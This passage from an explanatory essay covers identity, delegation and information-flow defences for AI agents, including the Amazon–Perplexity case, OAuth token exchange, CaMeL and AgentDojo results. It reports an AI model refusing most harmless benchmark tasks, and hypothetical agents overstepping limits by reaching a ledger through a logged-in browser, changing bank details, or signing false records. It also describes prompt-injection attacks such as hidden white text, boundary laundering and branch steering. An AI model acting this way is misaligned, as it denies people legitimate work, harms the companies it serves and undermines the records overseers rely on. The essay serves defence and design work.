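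The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, agreed with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her central finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused it, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. The appeals court overturned the order on August 4.

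The hacking law punishes a person who gains access without authorization, so the appeals court decided the matter by asking who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The judges wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the person using it was the customer. Perplexity might receive screenshots and send instructions, but that alone did not count as entering Amazon's servers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals. They found Amazon's evidence of a security risk limited, and its complaint about a worse shopping experience rather abstract.

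EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in support of this reading, called it right "as both a legal and technical matter". The judges predicted only that Amazon will probably lose on two hacking claims, and said they were not setting up a legal regime for agents. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, points out that they left open other claims against Perplexity. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on the same article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for the customers. If they are the ones who accessed the site, Amazon might in theory pursue them.

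Amazon asked for a rehearing. MLex (2026) quotes Amazon's warning about "potentially destructive AI agents" and its claim that site owners are best placed to guard against them. The court denied the request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. That filing is the latest reported step as of early December 2026, and the case has not reached a final judgment.

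The ruling does not require Amazon to serve agents. In the same week as its new complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, and told users that unauthorised agents break its conditions of use. Amazon said that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

The ruling fits the outside-client model well on the question of access to records. Amazon's server treats the customer as the only caller, and object-level authorization keeps that customer's agent out of other accounts, whether or not the agent identifies itself. Identification matters more when many agents fail together. If a hostile product review could manipulate every copy of one shopping agent, the retailer would receive thousands of unwanted orders from unconnected customers. With a reliable label, the retailer could pause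 that agent without affecting other orders.

### What a signature proves

A user-agent string is not a reliable label, because any program can send any text. Web Bot Auth is a proposed replacement that uses signatures. Engineers at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, and at Google wrote early drafts, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, took up the work in 2025. It goes roughly as follows:

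1. The company that operates an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one on its own website.
2. When the agent contacts a shop, its software uses the private key to sign part of the request, including the shop's address and an expiry time. It can also say where to find the public key.
3. The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature.
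4. The shop decides whether to serve, slow down or block that operator's agents.

A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's private key recently signed a request for this shop. A rival can't forge it, and it won't work at another shop. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests in 2025.

The signature doesn't prove that a customer asked for the purchase, which would require something more, such as a delegation token. It also doesn't show what the agent has read. An agent that has just followed malicious instructions in a review signs its next request exactly as before.

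The signature also doesn't show which model is running. In Nguyen and Husain's experiment, the agents' certificates stayed valid when an attacker swapped one model for another. Identity checks caught none of the swaps, while comparing the running model with the approved one caught all of them. Their software applies this comparison to outside agents by requiring a signed report of the caller's model, tools and standing instructions. But the report comes from the caller's own computer, so a dishonest operator could falsify it. None of these checks helped against prompt injection, which the system stopped about half the time with or without them.

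A missing signature doesn't prove that a human sent the request. Signatures let honest operators distinguish themselves from impostors, but they don't reveal agents whose operators choose not to sign. Whether operators sign will probably depend on how shops treat signed requests. If a signature mainly gets an agent blocked, as Perplexity feared with the user-agent string, operators have a good reason to leave it off. A shop that wants agents to identify themselves may have to offer something in return, such as higher rate limits.

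### Whether limits remove the need for trust

The attraction of the outside-client model is that nobody has to work out what an agent intends. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Only the server can move the money or change the record.
2. The server refuses any request that breaks its limits, whoever sends it and for whatever reason.
3. The worst an agent can do is therefore whatever the limits allow.
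4. A company that can afford that worst case doesn't need to trust the agent.

Nguyen and Husain's results give this some support. Prompt injection failed 93% of the time against one of their five models but never failed against two others, so the security of a company that relied on the model's judgement would have depended heavily on which model it bought. Software that refused requests without a key stopped all such requests on every model.

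The third step is true only of what happens through that server. It works best for payments, because the server can keep a running total. Other harms come from combinations of permitted requests that no total captures. In another of Nguyen and Husain's attacks, an agent made legitimate reads of a student's private data from two offices and built a combined profile. One of their six ordinary tasks also required reading from two offices, so a rule against the combination would have blocked legitimate work. Their system therefore allowed the combination and flagged it for a person to review later.

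A company can reply that servers can check a series of requests together. The invoice API's daily cap already does this for payments, and a server could also limit how many different suppliers' records an agent opens in a day. Such limits work when someone has identified the harmful series in advance and one server receives all of it. If the agent reads bank details through the ledger and sends them out through the mail system, neither server receives a request that looks odd. A shared gateway could compare the two requests, but it would still need a rule about what to look for.

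A server can refuse to make a payment, but once it has returned a supplier's account number, the number is in the agent's prompt and the server can no longer control it. Nguyen and Husain's system limited one sensitive office to returning a single record per request, which slows bulk theft but doesn't prevent it. At 60 requests a minute, an agent could copy 2,000 suppliers' records in about 33 minutes, while a limit of 40 requests a day would stretch that to 50 days.

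It is better for the API not to return data the agent doesn't need. The invoice agent never needs an account number, because the payment server looks it up. If the API leaves that field out, nobody can use an email to trick the agent into revealing it. But the agent does need to read invoices, which contain prices a competitor would like to see, so the company also needs to control where the agent can send data. Booth and colleagues list tracking data through an agent as a possible part of NIST's project, so that policies can take the sources of a request into account.

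Finally, the designers will not foresee every task. For example, a supplier might ask the company to split a payment between two invoices when the API has no operation for that. The agent can refer the case to a clerk, which is safe but slow. If the same request keeps arriving, the company can add a narrow operation for it. A general operation, such as "run any ledger command", would save the designers a lot of work but give the agent back nearly all the access they had removed, so the company should be wary of adding one.

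An agent that finds no suitable operation may also look for another way to access the system. Comet's Assistant doesn't need an API from Amazon, because it uses the web pages that Amazon built for people. The invoice agent could do the same if a clerk had left a browser on the agent's computer logged in to the ledger. It could then open the supplier's page and type the new account number, and the limits on the payment API would not apply.

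## The agent as a new kind of principal

An agent that uses a clerk's logged-in browser gets around the payment API because the ledger software can't tell the agent's requests from the clerk's. Under the distinct-principal model, the agent has its own identity and also names the clerk it is working for in its requests. The company still has to log the clerk out of that browser so that the agent can reach the ledger only under its own name. The ledger software can then apply stricter rules to the agent than to the clerk.

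Supporters of this model often call agents a new category of actor. Booth and colleagues treat that as an open question and ask the public how AI agents differ from other software agents.

### A test for a new category

Agents are a new category if they need a rule that a company can't write for a user, an employee or an ordinary service account. Other differences don't make them one. Contractors, for example, differ from employees in pay and legal status, but the main extra rule their accounts need is an end date, which any user account can have.

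Agents have four features that might call for such a rule. They act for a person without being that person, text they read can steer them, their owners can copy them at will, and they can create more agents.

Acting for a person is the most familiar of these. *AI Agent Identity*, from ZITADEL, which sells identity software, lists three kinds of requester: a person, a machine process with a fixed job, and software that acts for a person under a limited, revocable grant. ZITADEL puts agents in the last group. OAuth, a family of standards for granting access, has handled that group since 2007. A calendar app that reads its user's email works this way.

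So rules such as "this software may do these things for this clerk" have existed for nearly twenty years. An ordinary service account can't express such a rule because it carries only one name. ZITADEL says a service account is good enough for an agent if no other program shares it, but each grant of authority must be traceable to a specific task and to whoever authorised it. Standard service accounts don't provide that traceability. In this respect, agents seem new compared with the accounts many companies give them, but not compared with OAuth apps.

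### A token that names both the clerk and the agent

The OAuth standard for token exchange, by Jones and colleagues, shows how delegation works in practice. An authorization server, the program that issues tokens, accepts existing tokens and returns a new one. Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay invoice 4417:

1. The clerk logs in, and the agent's harness receives a token that represents the clerk. This is the subject token.
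2. The harness also has a token that proves the agent's own identity, called the actor token.
3. The harness sends both to the authorization server, along with the system it wants to use (the payment software) and the permissions it wants there.
4. The authorization server checks both tokens and applies the company's rules. The clerk's token may contain a field called "may_act", which names who is allowed to act for the clerk.
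5. The server issues a new token. Its subject is the clerk, and a field called "act" names the agent. The token also lists the permitted actions and an expiry time.
6. The harness attaches the new token to the payment request. The payment software checks the token and can log both names.

Without an "act" field, the new token would identify only the clerk to the payment software. This is impersonation. McGuinness, in *Agents Don't Need Your Passport, They Need Your Authority*, objects that impersonation also doesn't record the purpose of the agent's access. With delegation, the company can revoke the agent's authority while the clerk keeps working.

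A thief can still copy a delegation token, and NIST points out that an ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. It recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a private key. The harness signs each request with that key, so a thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it without the key. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on keeping tokens away from attackers.

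The standard specifies the exchange but leaves the decision in step 4 to the company. An authorization server could follow the standard exactly and still give the agent every permission the clerk has.

### Where three sets of permissions overlap

A safer server would grant only the permissions that appear in three sets at once:

effective permission = U ∩ A ∩ T

U is what the user may do, A is what the agent may do and T is what the task needs. The symbol ∩ means the intersection, the items that the sets have in common. For the payment of invoice 4417, the sets might be:

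- U = {read invoices, pay invoices, change bank details, issue refunds}
- A = {read invoices, pay invoices, change bank details}
- T = {read invoices, pay invoices}

The intersection is {read invoices, pay invoices}. If the invoice email contains the white text, the ledger software blocks the change of bank details, even though the clerk and the agent are both allowed to make such changes at other times.

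The rule also handles a simple confused deputy problem. Suppose a trainee who may only read invoices asks the agent to pay one. The agent has permission to pay, but the trainee doesn't, so the intersection is {read invoices} and the payment fails.

A shared service account gives a very different result. Suppose "finance-service" works for the clerk, the trainee and a payroll manager. It needs every permission that any of them might use, which is the union of their sets. The table compares what each person could get done by asking software to pay invoice 4417:

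| Person | Own permissions | Through the agent, with delegation | Through the shared account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Read invoices, pay invoices, change bank details, issue refunds | Read invoices, pay invoices | All six permissions |
| Trainee | Read invoices | Read invoices | All six permissions |
| Payroll manager | View salaries, change salaries | Nothing | All six permissions |

Many websites have worked with one powerful account for years, because ordinary code checks what each visitor may do before the account is used. The arrangement is much riskier if the only check is a language model that a stranger's email can steer. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a hypothetical purchasing agent that a team in a hurry sets up on an existing service account with broad permissions. Within two weeks, the agent has placed orders without competition, renewed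 contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details during a routine to "fix" data. The harm in this example requires no attacker, only an account with permissions left over from another job.

The intersection rule can block legitimate work. It would have protected the billing records that Hardy's compiler overwrote, because the user had no right to write to that file. But ordinary users had no right to write to the statistics file either, so the rule would also have stopped the compiler from updating it. An agent may likewise need to do things that no user is allowed to do, such as adding entries to a log that staff can't edit. The company can cover those actions with a separate token that names only the agent.

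Sometimes an agent acts without a request from a user. If it runs at six every morning and pays whatever is due, no user's permissions can go into U. The company could drop U and rely on the other two sets, or use the permissions of a named sponsor, the person who answers for the agent. Bradshaw counts a missing sponsor among the faults in the imagined purchasing system. The sponsor should probably not be the finance director, because the director's permissions would exclude almost nothing.

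An agent may also work for several people within one task, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out. If the trainee and the clerk both contribute to a request, limiting the agent to the permissions they share would block the payment. Using a separate token for each step avoids this, but the harness must then track whose request each step serves.

T is the hardest set to define. Rich Authorization Requests, a newer addition to OAuth, lets a token carry details such as one invoice, one supplier and one amount, so the company can state T precisely if it knows what the task is. But suppose the clerk tells the agent to "deal with this supplier's email", and the email seems to announce a new bank account. Changing bank details is then part of the task, so it is in all three sets and the instruction in the white text is allowed.

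### Data, copies and sub-agents

To stop that change, the company might want a rule such as "the agent may change bank details unless it has read an outsider's email since the task began". None of the three sets reflects whether the agent has read such an email, because the clerk, the agent and the task may be the same either way.

Companies have similar rules for a few employees. A banker who has read about a planned merger may not trade the two companies' shares. But the bank can't record everything the banker reads, so it relies partly on the banker's honesty. An agent's harness can record everything that enters the prompt, and software could check that record before each action. Ordinary accounts list what their holder may do but don't track what the holder has just read. The best reason to treat agents as a new category is therefore that the data they read can steer them.

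The ability to copy agents is a weaker reason for a new category. Companies have run identical copies of ordinary programs for years, and SPIFFE, one of the standards that NIST recommends for agents, issues short-lived identities to running programs. Two copies of a model may make the same mistake, so the ledger software could refuse to let an agent confirm a change entered by another agent running on the same model. Some companies already forbid employees to check their relatives' work, and access-control software can compare the attributes of two accounts. The check would need an extra field for the model in each agent's record, which is a fairly small addition.

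Sub-agents are harder to classify. Unlike an employee, who can only ask existing colleagues for help, an agent can create a helper at any time, and the helper needs an identity and permissions. Ordinary programs also start other programs, which often inherit all of the first program's permissions. For agents, the permissions should shrink at each step. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance says that agents should delegate without approval only if the grant has an expiry time and the system records the chain of grants. It also says companies should keep a registry of agents and deny access to any agent that isn't in it.

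Token exchange can record such a chain. If the invoice agent starts a helper to read attachments, the helper's token names the clerk as subject and the helper in the "act" field, with the invoice agent nested inside it. However, Jones and colleagues instruct the receiving system to treat earlier actors as information only and ignore them when it decides on access, so the authorization server has to narrow the permissions when it issues each token. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, says that NIST's concept paper leaves long chains as an open question, and that companies whose designs depend on them should "expect to pioneer". A draft standard called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry the original authorization along the chain and help ensure that it narrows at each step.

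Narrow permissions for a helper are useful, but they don't stop it from influencing other agents. Suppose a helper can only read invoices, and white text in an attachment manipulates it. It can't edit the ledger, but it can tell the invoice agent that the supplier has a new account number. The invoice agent treats that report like any other tool output and may use its own wider permissions to change the number.

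### What standards bodies and vendors are building

In *Identity, Authorization, and Trust in Agentic LLM Systems*, Vargas, Xu and colleagues distinguish delegation, where an agent gets its authority from someone else, from peer trust, where one agent has to decide whether to rely on another. Most current work concerns delegation.

In its August 2026 post, NIST wrote that companies need to treat agents as "first-class entities". Each agent would have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. NIST thinks that existing ways of delegating access can handle many uses inside a company. It is less confident about consumers' agents, where work on credentials that link an agent to its user is still at an early stage. It also expects people to keep sharing passwords with their agents unless the secure method is just as easy.

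NIST followed this in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Both are blog posts, so companies don't have to follow either.

Microsoft already sells a version of this idea, Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own type of identity in the directory where a company keeps its user accounts. An administrator can create many agent identities from one template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint, and can assign each a human sponsor. An agent can act for a user or under its own authority. The blueprint holds the credentials that its agents use to get tokens, so an administrator can cut off all of them by disabling the blueprint. But a thief who stole the blueprint's credentials could pose as any of its agents.

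The earlier *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, January 2025) proposes extending OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect so that delegation to agents can be authenticated, authorized and audited. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets out what the agent may do. The paper also suggests translating a user's plain-language instructions into formal access rules. For example, "pay the paper supplier, but nothing over $5,000" would become a rule that the payment software can enforce. If a language model does the translation, a person should check the result, because a mistake there would affect every later decision.

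Nguyen and Husain, whose experiment with student records tested limits on outside agents, proposed a design in 2026 for trust between organisations without a central authority. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and agrees to accept certificates from the others in its group. A receiving system checks that an approved organisation issued the certificate, that it hasn't expired and that it identifies one of that organisation's own agents.

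The system stopped 84% of attacks with every defence on, including limits on individual actions, compared with 43% when the only protection was a model's own refusal. Checking only that a caller had a key stopped 56% of attempts that used a stolen or forged certificate, and adding the certificate checks raised this to 100%. The defences added about 174 millionths of a second to each request. But the whole experiment was a simulation inside one program, so it shows that the checks can work together, not how they would perform between real companies.

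Nguyen and Husain also tie an agent's identity to its model, tools and standing instructions. This is sensible because a certificate that names only "the invoice agent" stays valid after someone rewrites the agent's instructions. In their tests, models refused to follow tampered instructions 27% of the time, while comparing the instructions with an approved copy stopped every attempt. The system makes this comparison only where a request first enters the group, so it doesn't check other agents that the request reaches later.

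### How much of the dispute is verbal

The six agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate guidance want each agent to be a distinct principal, but want organisations to handle AI security within established frameworks. They argue that AI systems are still IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the usual threats. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) similarly recommends that agents have distinct identities and that companies extend their existing identity systems rather than replace them.

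Others think that existing systems don't fit agents. Infosys says that companies' identity systems are built on assumptions about human users that agents violate. Nguyen and Husain review the main identity technologies and conclude that each works well for its original purpose, but that none was designed for an actor that delegates work on its own and behaves differently depending on its model and instructions.

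These positions are closer than they sound, because part of the dispute is over what "new category" means. It can mean a new type of record in a company's directory or a separate security framework. The agencies support a new type of record and reject a separate framework, so their advice is consistent. Most of the critics also want new records, fields and checks on top of existing standards. Infosys builds its own design from short-lived credentials and token exchange, which both predate today's agents. Nguyen and Husain say that their system contains no new cryptography and reuses a known design for each part.

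Readers' comments on the NIST post show that some disagreement remains. One reader objects that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. The same is true of clerks, so the objection doesn't show that agents need a different system. Another reader describes an agent that receives permission at the start of a job, then switches tools, hands work to another agent and finds a different route to its goal. Each step may be authorized even though the job as a whole no longer matches anything the user intended. Limiting permissions to those the task needs helps only if someone can say what the task still needs after the agent has changed its plan.

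A third comment, from a company working on an alternative, is about agents that cooperate across organisations. Each organisation has to trust the others' administrators, keys and servers, and these dependencies add up as more agents join. The commenter wants a new foundation that lets outsiders verify those dependencies. Nguyen and Husain's certificates address part of this problem, but a receiving organisation still has to trust its partner to issue them honestly.

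There is not much evidence yet on whether existing frameworks would be enough, because many companies haven't applied them to agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, describes a gap between what people expect of identity systems for agents and what organisations have put in place. If an agent does damage through a shared account that never expires, the incident is little evidence of how the agent would have behaved under a short-lived delegation token. A company can fix the shared account now, before deciding whether agents are a new category.

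### What an identity record leaves out

Suppose the clerk tells the agent to deal with the supplier's email, and the agent obeys the white text. The ledger will show that the invoice agent changed the account number for this clerk as part of this task, but not that a stranger chose the number.

Signing an agent's record doesn't show that the record is true, just as a Web Bot Auth signature doesn't show what a shopping agent has read. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) adds that a signature doesn't establish that the signer was authorized, meant well or told the truth. A misaligned agent can use a valid key to sign a false record of a phone call.

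The record is still useful because it lets the company list every other change the agent made that week. It names the clerk, but the clerk asked the agent only to deal with an email and never told it to send money to a thief. The entry alone therefore doesn't justify disciplining the clerk, although SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, argues that signed records trace each action to a responsible party.

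Records can also be missing. Brömme proposes a simple measure of coverage:

C = M ÷ N

N is the number of events that should have left a record, and M is the number of those for which the company has a validated one. If the ledger shows 50 changes of bank details last month, each of which required a phone call, and the company finds 47 call records, coverage is 47 ÷ 50, or 94%, and someone should look into the other three. The company has to take the 50 from the ledger, because if it counted only the calls the agent reported, the missing ones would drop out of both numbers and coverage would always look perfect. Even with 50 records for 50 changes, the agent could have invented any of the calls.

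## Permissions that change with what the agent has read

An identity record lists what the invoice agent may do, but not what it has just read. The company needs software to track what the agent reads, so that it can withdraw the agent's permission to change bank details once the agent has opened an outsider's email.

The company could give the agent two logins, a normal one and a weaker one for use after it has read an email. But some program would still have to detect when to switch. Two logins also couldn't handle a single request that combines data from different sources, such as a payment with an amount from an approved order and an account number from an email. Information-flow control can handle both problems with rules that track where data came from and restrict what it may influence or where it may go.

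### Rules for secrecy and rules for integrity

In the early 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula set out rules for computers that held US military secrets. Under these rules, a program can't read data above its clearance or write data to a level below its own. A program that has opened a secret file therefore can't copy it into an unclassified one, even if someone has tampered with the program.

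In 1977, Kenneth Biba reversed these rules to protect integrity, meaning the reliability of data. A program may not read data less reliable than itself or write to data more reliable than itself. In one variant, a program may read less reliable data, but its own reliability level then falls to match. Under that variant, an invoice agent could edit the ledger only until it opened its first email from a supplier.

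Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe how this works for agents, with a label on each piece of data. One part of the label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and another marks it as public or secret. If software or a model produces z from x and y, the label of z is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ takes the more restrictive marking in each part. A summary that combines a supplier's email (untrusted, public) with figures from the ledger (trusted, secret) is therefore untrusted and secret.

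Before each tool call, software compares the labels with a policy for that tool. Kolluri and colleagues think two policies are enough for most practical cases. Under "trusted action", the tool runs only if the decision to call it and any arguments that need to be reliable are based on trusted data. Under "permitted flow", the tool may send data only to people with permission to read it. The company could use trusted action for changes to the ledger and permitted flow for outgoing email, which would stop the agent from emailing one supplier's bank details to another.

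These rules are hard to use with language models, because anything in a prompt can affect anything in the output. Once an agent has read one email, the rules treat everything it writes afterwards as untrusted, so an agent whose job starts with reading emails could never pay an invoice.

### CaMeL, step by step

Edoardo Debenedetti and others proposed a way around this in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. Their system, CaMeL, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it builds on his own 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. Suppose a clerk types "Pay the invoice in this supplier's latest email":

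1. A planning model receives the clerk's sentence and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets the invoice number and amount from it, and pays that amount to the supplier's account in the ledger.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
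3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email, including the white text. It returns only an invoice number and an amount.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its origin. The amount came from the email, so it carries the email's tag. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the tags also record who may read each value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policy. For payments, the policy might require an account number from the ledger and an amount that matches an approved order.

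The white text is an instruction to change bank details, but the program has no step that edits the ledger, and the quarantined model can't add one. The attacker can at most make the quarantined model return a false invoice number or amount, and step 5 would catch an amount that doesn't match the order.

Now suppose the clerk types "Update this supplier's bank details from its latest email". This time the program includes a change to the ledger, and the white text could make the quarantined model return the thief's account number. Dividing the agent between two models would not prevent that. The DeepMind paper gives an example of this weakness in Willison's original design. If a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, an attacker could alter the notes that contain Bob's address. CaMeL adds the tags for this reason. The account number has the email's tag and the policy for ledger changes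 requires a trusted source, so the interpreter stops to ask the clerk.

A supplier's genuine new account number would have the same tag, so the interpreter would stop for that too, and the clerk would still have to phone the supplier.

### The Agents Rule of Two

CaMeL requires a special interpreter and a tag on every value. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that a developer can apply with a pencil. Until models can reliably resist prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

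- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work without supervision, such as a person's approval. The invoice agent has all three, because it reads suppliers' emails, sees the ledger and makes payments. The rule would therefore forbid the current setup, and the company would have to remove one of the properties.

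The company could let the agent read email only from suppliers on file, but a thief may have broken into a supplier's mailbox. It could have the agent prepare payments for a clerk to approve, which is safer but gives up much of the benefit of an agent. Or it could use one agent to read emails without access to the ledger and another to pay invoices without reading emails. That works only if the two pass each other nothing but an invoice number and an amount.

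The rule also treats a $40 payment to an account that has been in the ledger for ten years the same as a change of bank details, while a CaMeL policy can allow the payment and stop the change. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and notes that it doesn't address agents' mistakes. Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if users approve warnings without reading them.

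### How well fixed plans work

The usual test for these defences is *AgentDojo*, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a text file. The researchers paired these tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, to make 629 attack cases. They count how many tasks an agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Ordinary code checks the results, because an injection that works on the agent might also work on a language model acting as judge.

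Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo for teams in which one agent gives work to several specialists. They compared teams with no defense, teams in which each agent used CaMeL, and teams that used multi-CaMeL, the paper's own extension. They left out data policies, so the results show the effect of separating plans from untrusted text.

| Model | Tasks completed: undefended / CaMeL / multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded: undefended / CaMeL / multi-CaMeL |
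|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% | 1.5% / 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% | 2.1% / 0% / 0% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on GPT-4.1 but halved the number of tasks the model completed. The number fell much less for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 with no defence and 84.4% with either defence.

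GPT-5.5 may still need a defence even though no attack succeeded against it in the undefended condition, because the test used the benchmark's stock attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks can beat defences that stop nearly all stock attacks. A fixed plan protects differently from a model's own resistance, because no wording in an email can add a step to a program that the planning model has already written.

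How many tasks CaMeL completes also depends on how researchers set it up. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL on the full original benchmark in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The SecureClaw system, which lets the agent see each result before choosing its next step, completed 59, but a small share of the attacks on it succeeded.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control. Many real agents ask a person to approve every important action, but benchmarks let the undefended agent act without approval and give the defended one no human help when a policy blocks it. The researchers propose measuring both how many approvals an agent needs and how many tasks it completes. On AgentDojo, even basic information-flow control reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5, and the agent completed no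 fewer tasks.

### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in the table all used a method that Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. They demonstrate it with three agents running on GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL. A user asks the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. A database agent fetches the applications, one of which contains an instruction to email everything to an outsider. The coordinating agent's program puts the summary into a message to a notification agent. That agent treats the message as its user's request, so its planning model reads the hidden instruction and adds an email to the outsider.

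The invoice agent would have the same problem if it passed a supplier's words to a helper as part of an instruction. Multi-CaMeL gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, which may not contain anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries data along with its tags, and the receiving agent's planning model never receives that data. No attack in the table succeeded against this arrangement. Peters-Gill and colleagues have proved that it works for agents in a hierarchy, but have not yet proved it for agents that share a message board or talk to each other freely.

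### Who writes the policies

Willison's main worry is that somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. He has worked in application security for two decades and says he still has trouble thinking such rules through. If the policies are too strict, the system keeps asking for approval until people agree to everything.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured how strict policies affect task completion on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of tasks without its policies and 37.5% with them. Their own agent, RANDORI, completed 75% with its rules always on. They ran only 16 banking tasks, three times each, so the gap between 66.7% and 75% could easily be chance. The drop to 37.5% is harder to dismiss, because CaMeL's completion rate also dropped with another model, MiMo-v2.5. A separate system, TypeGuard, also lost nearly half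 its completed Slack tasks when its developers turned policies on.

RANDORI avoids much of this loss through endorsement, an explicit step that changes a value's label from untrusted to trusted. Its planning model writes any endorsements into the program before it sees outside data. It first tests the program in a simulated environment, where it can correct errors without reading anything an attacker wrote. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the share of tasks completed fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

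Kolluri and colleagues have the user endorse data instead. In their example, a harmless email lists ten jobs, and endorsing the email once replaces ten separate approvals. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, also takes the policies into account when it plans, so it can avoid steps that would need approval. Compared with FIDES, the Microsoft system it extends, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks without human help and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

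Endorsing whole emails would be dangerous for the invoice company. The clerk would see an ordinary invoice and endorse the email, which would make the white text trusted too. It would be safer for the clerk to phone the supplier and then endorse only the account number.

The company also needs few policies if its agent has few tools. Three rules, for payments, ledger changes and outgoing email, would cover most of the invoice agent's work. The finance department could write these once instead of leaving each clerk to decide. Some rules concern the order of events, such as "make no payment to a new account until the bank has confirmed who owns it". *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for such rules, so that software can check a plan against them before the plan runs.

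Even a well-written policy fails if the software loses track of a label. Say a program sets a flag to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the flag stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though the email's author determined its value. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter has this flaw. They built RANDORI in a language whose label tracking they proved correct with a computer-checked proof.

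### Data that misleads without giving orders

Only two of 1,296 attacks on RANDORI succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The agent did what the user asked, but with false information. CaMeL's original evaluation included the same case, and its designers placed it outside the threats they were trying to stop.

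The invoice company is exposed to the same trick. A thief who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can write, "We have moved to a new bank, and this is our new account number." Honest suppliers send messages like this too, and it contains no hidden instruction to block. The software can't use labels to determine whether the statement is true, but they do show that the account number came from an email and is therefore the one value someone needs to verify before the ledger changes.

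False data can also determine which part of a plan runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A plan for browsing the web usually includes a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can get the agent to click on an advertisement by disguising it as a cookie notice. Likewise, if the invoice agent's plan pays urgent invoices at once and leaves the rest until Friday, a thief can get an invoice paid at once by marking it "urgent".

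### Tasks that resist a fixed plan

If the clerk says "deal with this supplier's email", the planning model can't determine whether to pay an invoice, answer a question or correct an address, because it isn't allowed to read the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failed tasks under CaMeL and multi-CaMeL failed for this kind of reason, because the agent couldn't add a step after seeing the data. In some cases a helper couldn't find the requested records and returned similar ones, and the plan continued with those. In the same way, an invoice agent might request March's invoice, receive April's and pay it.

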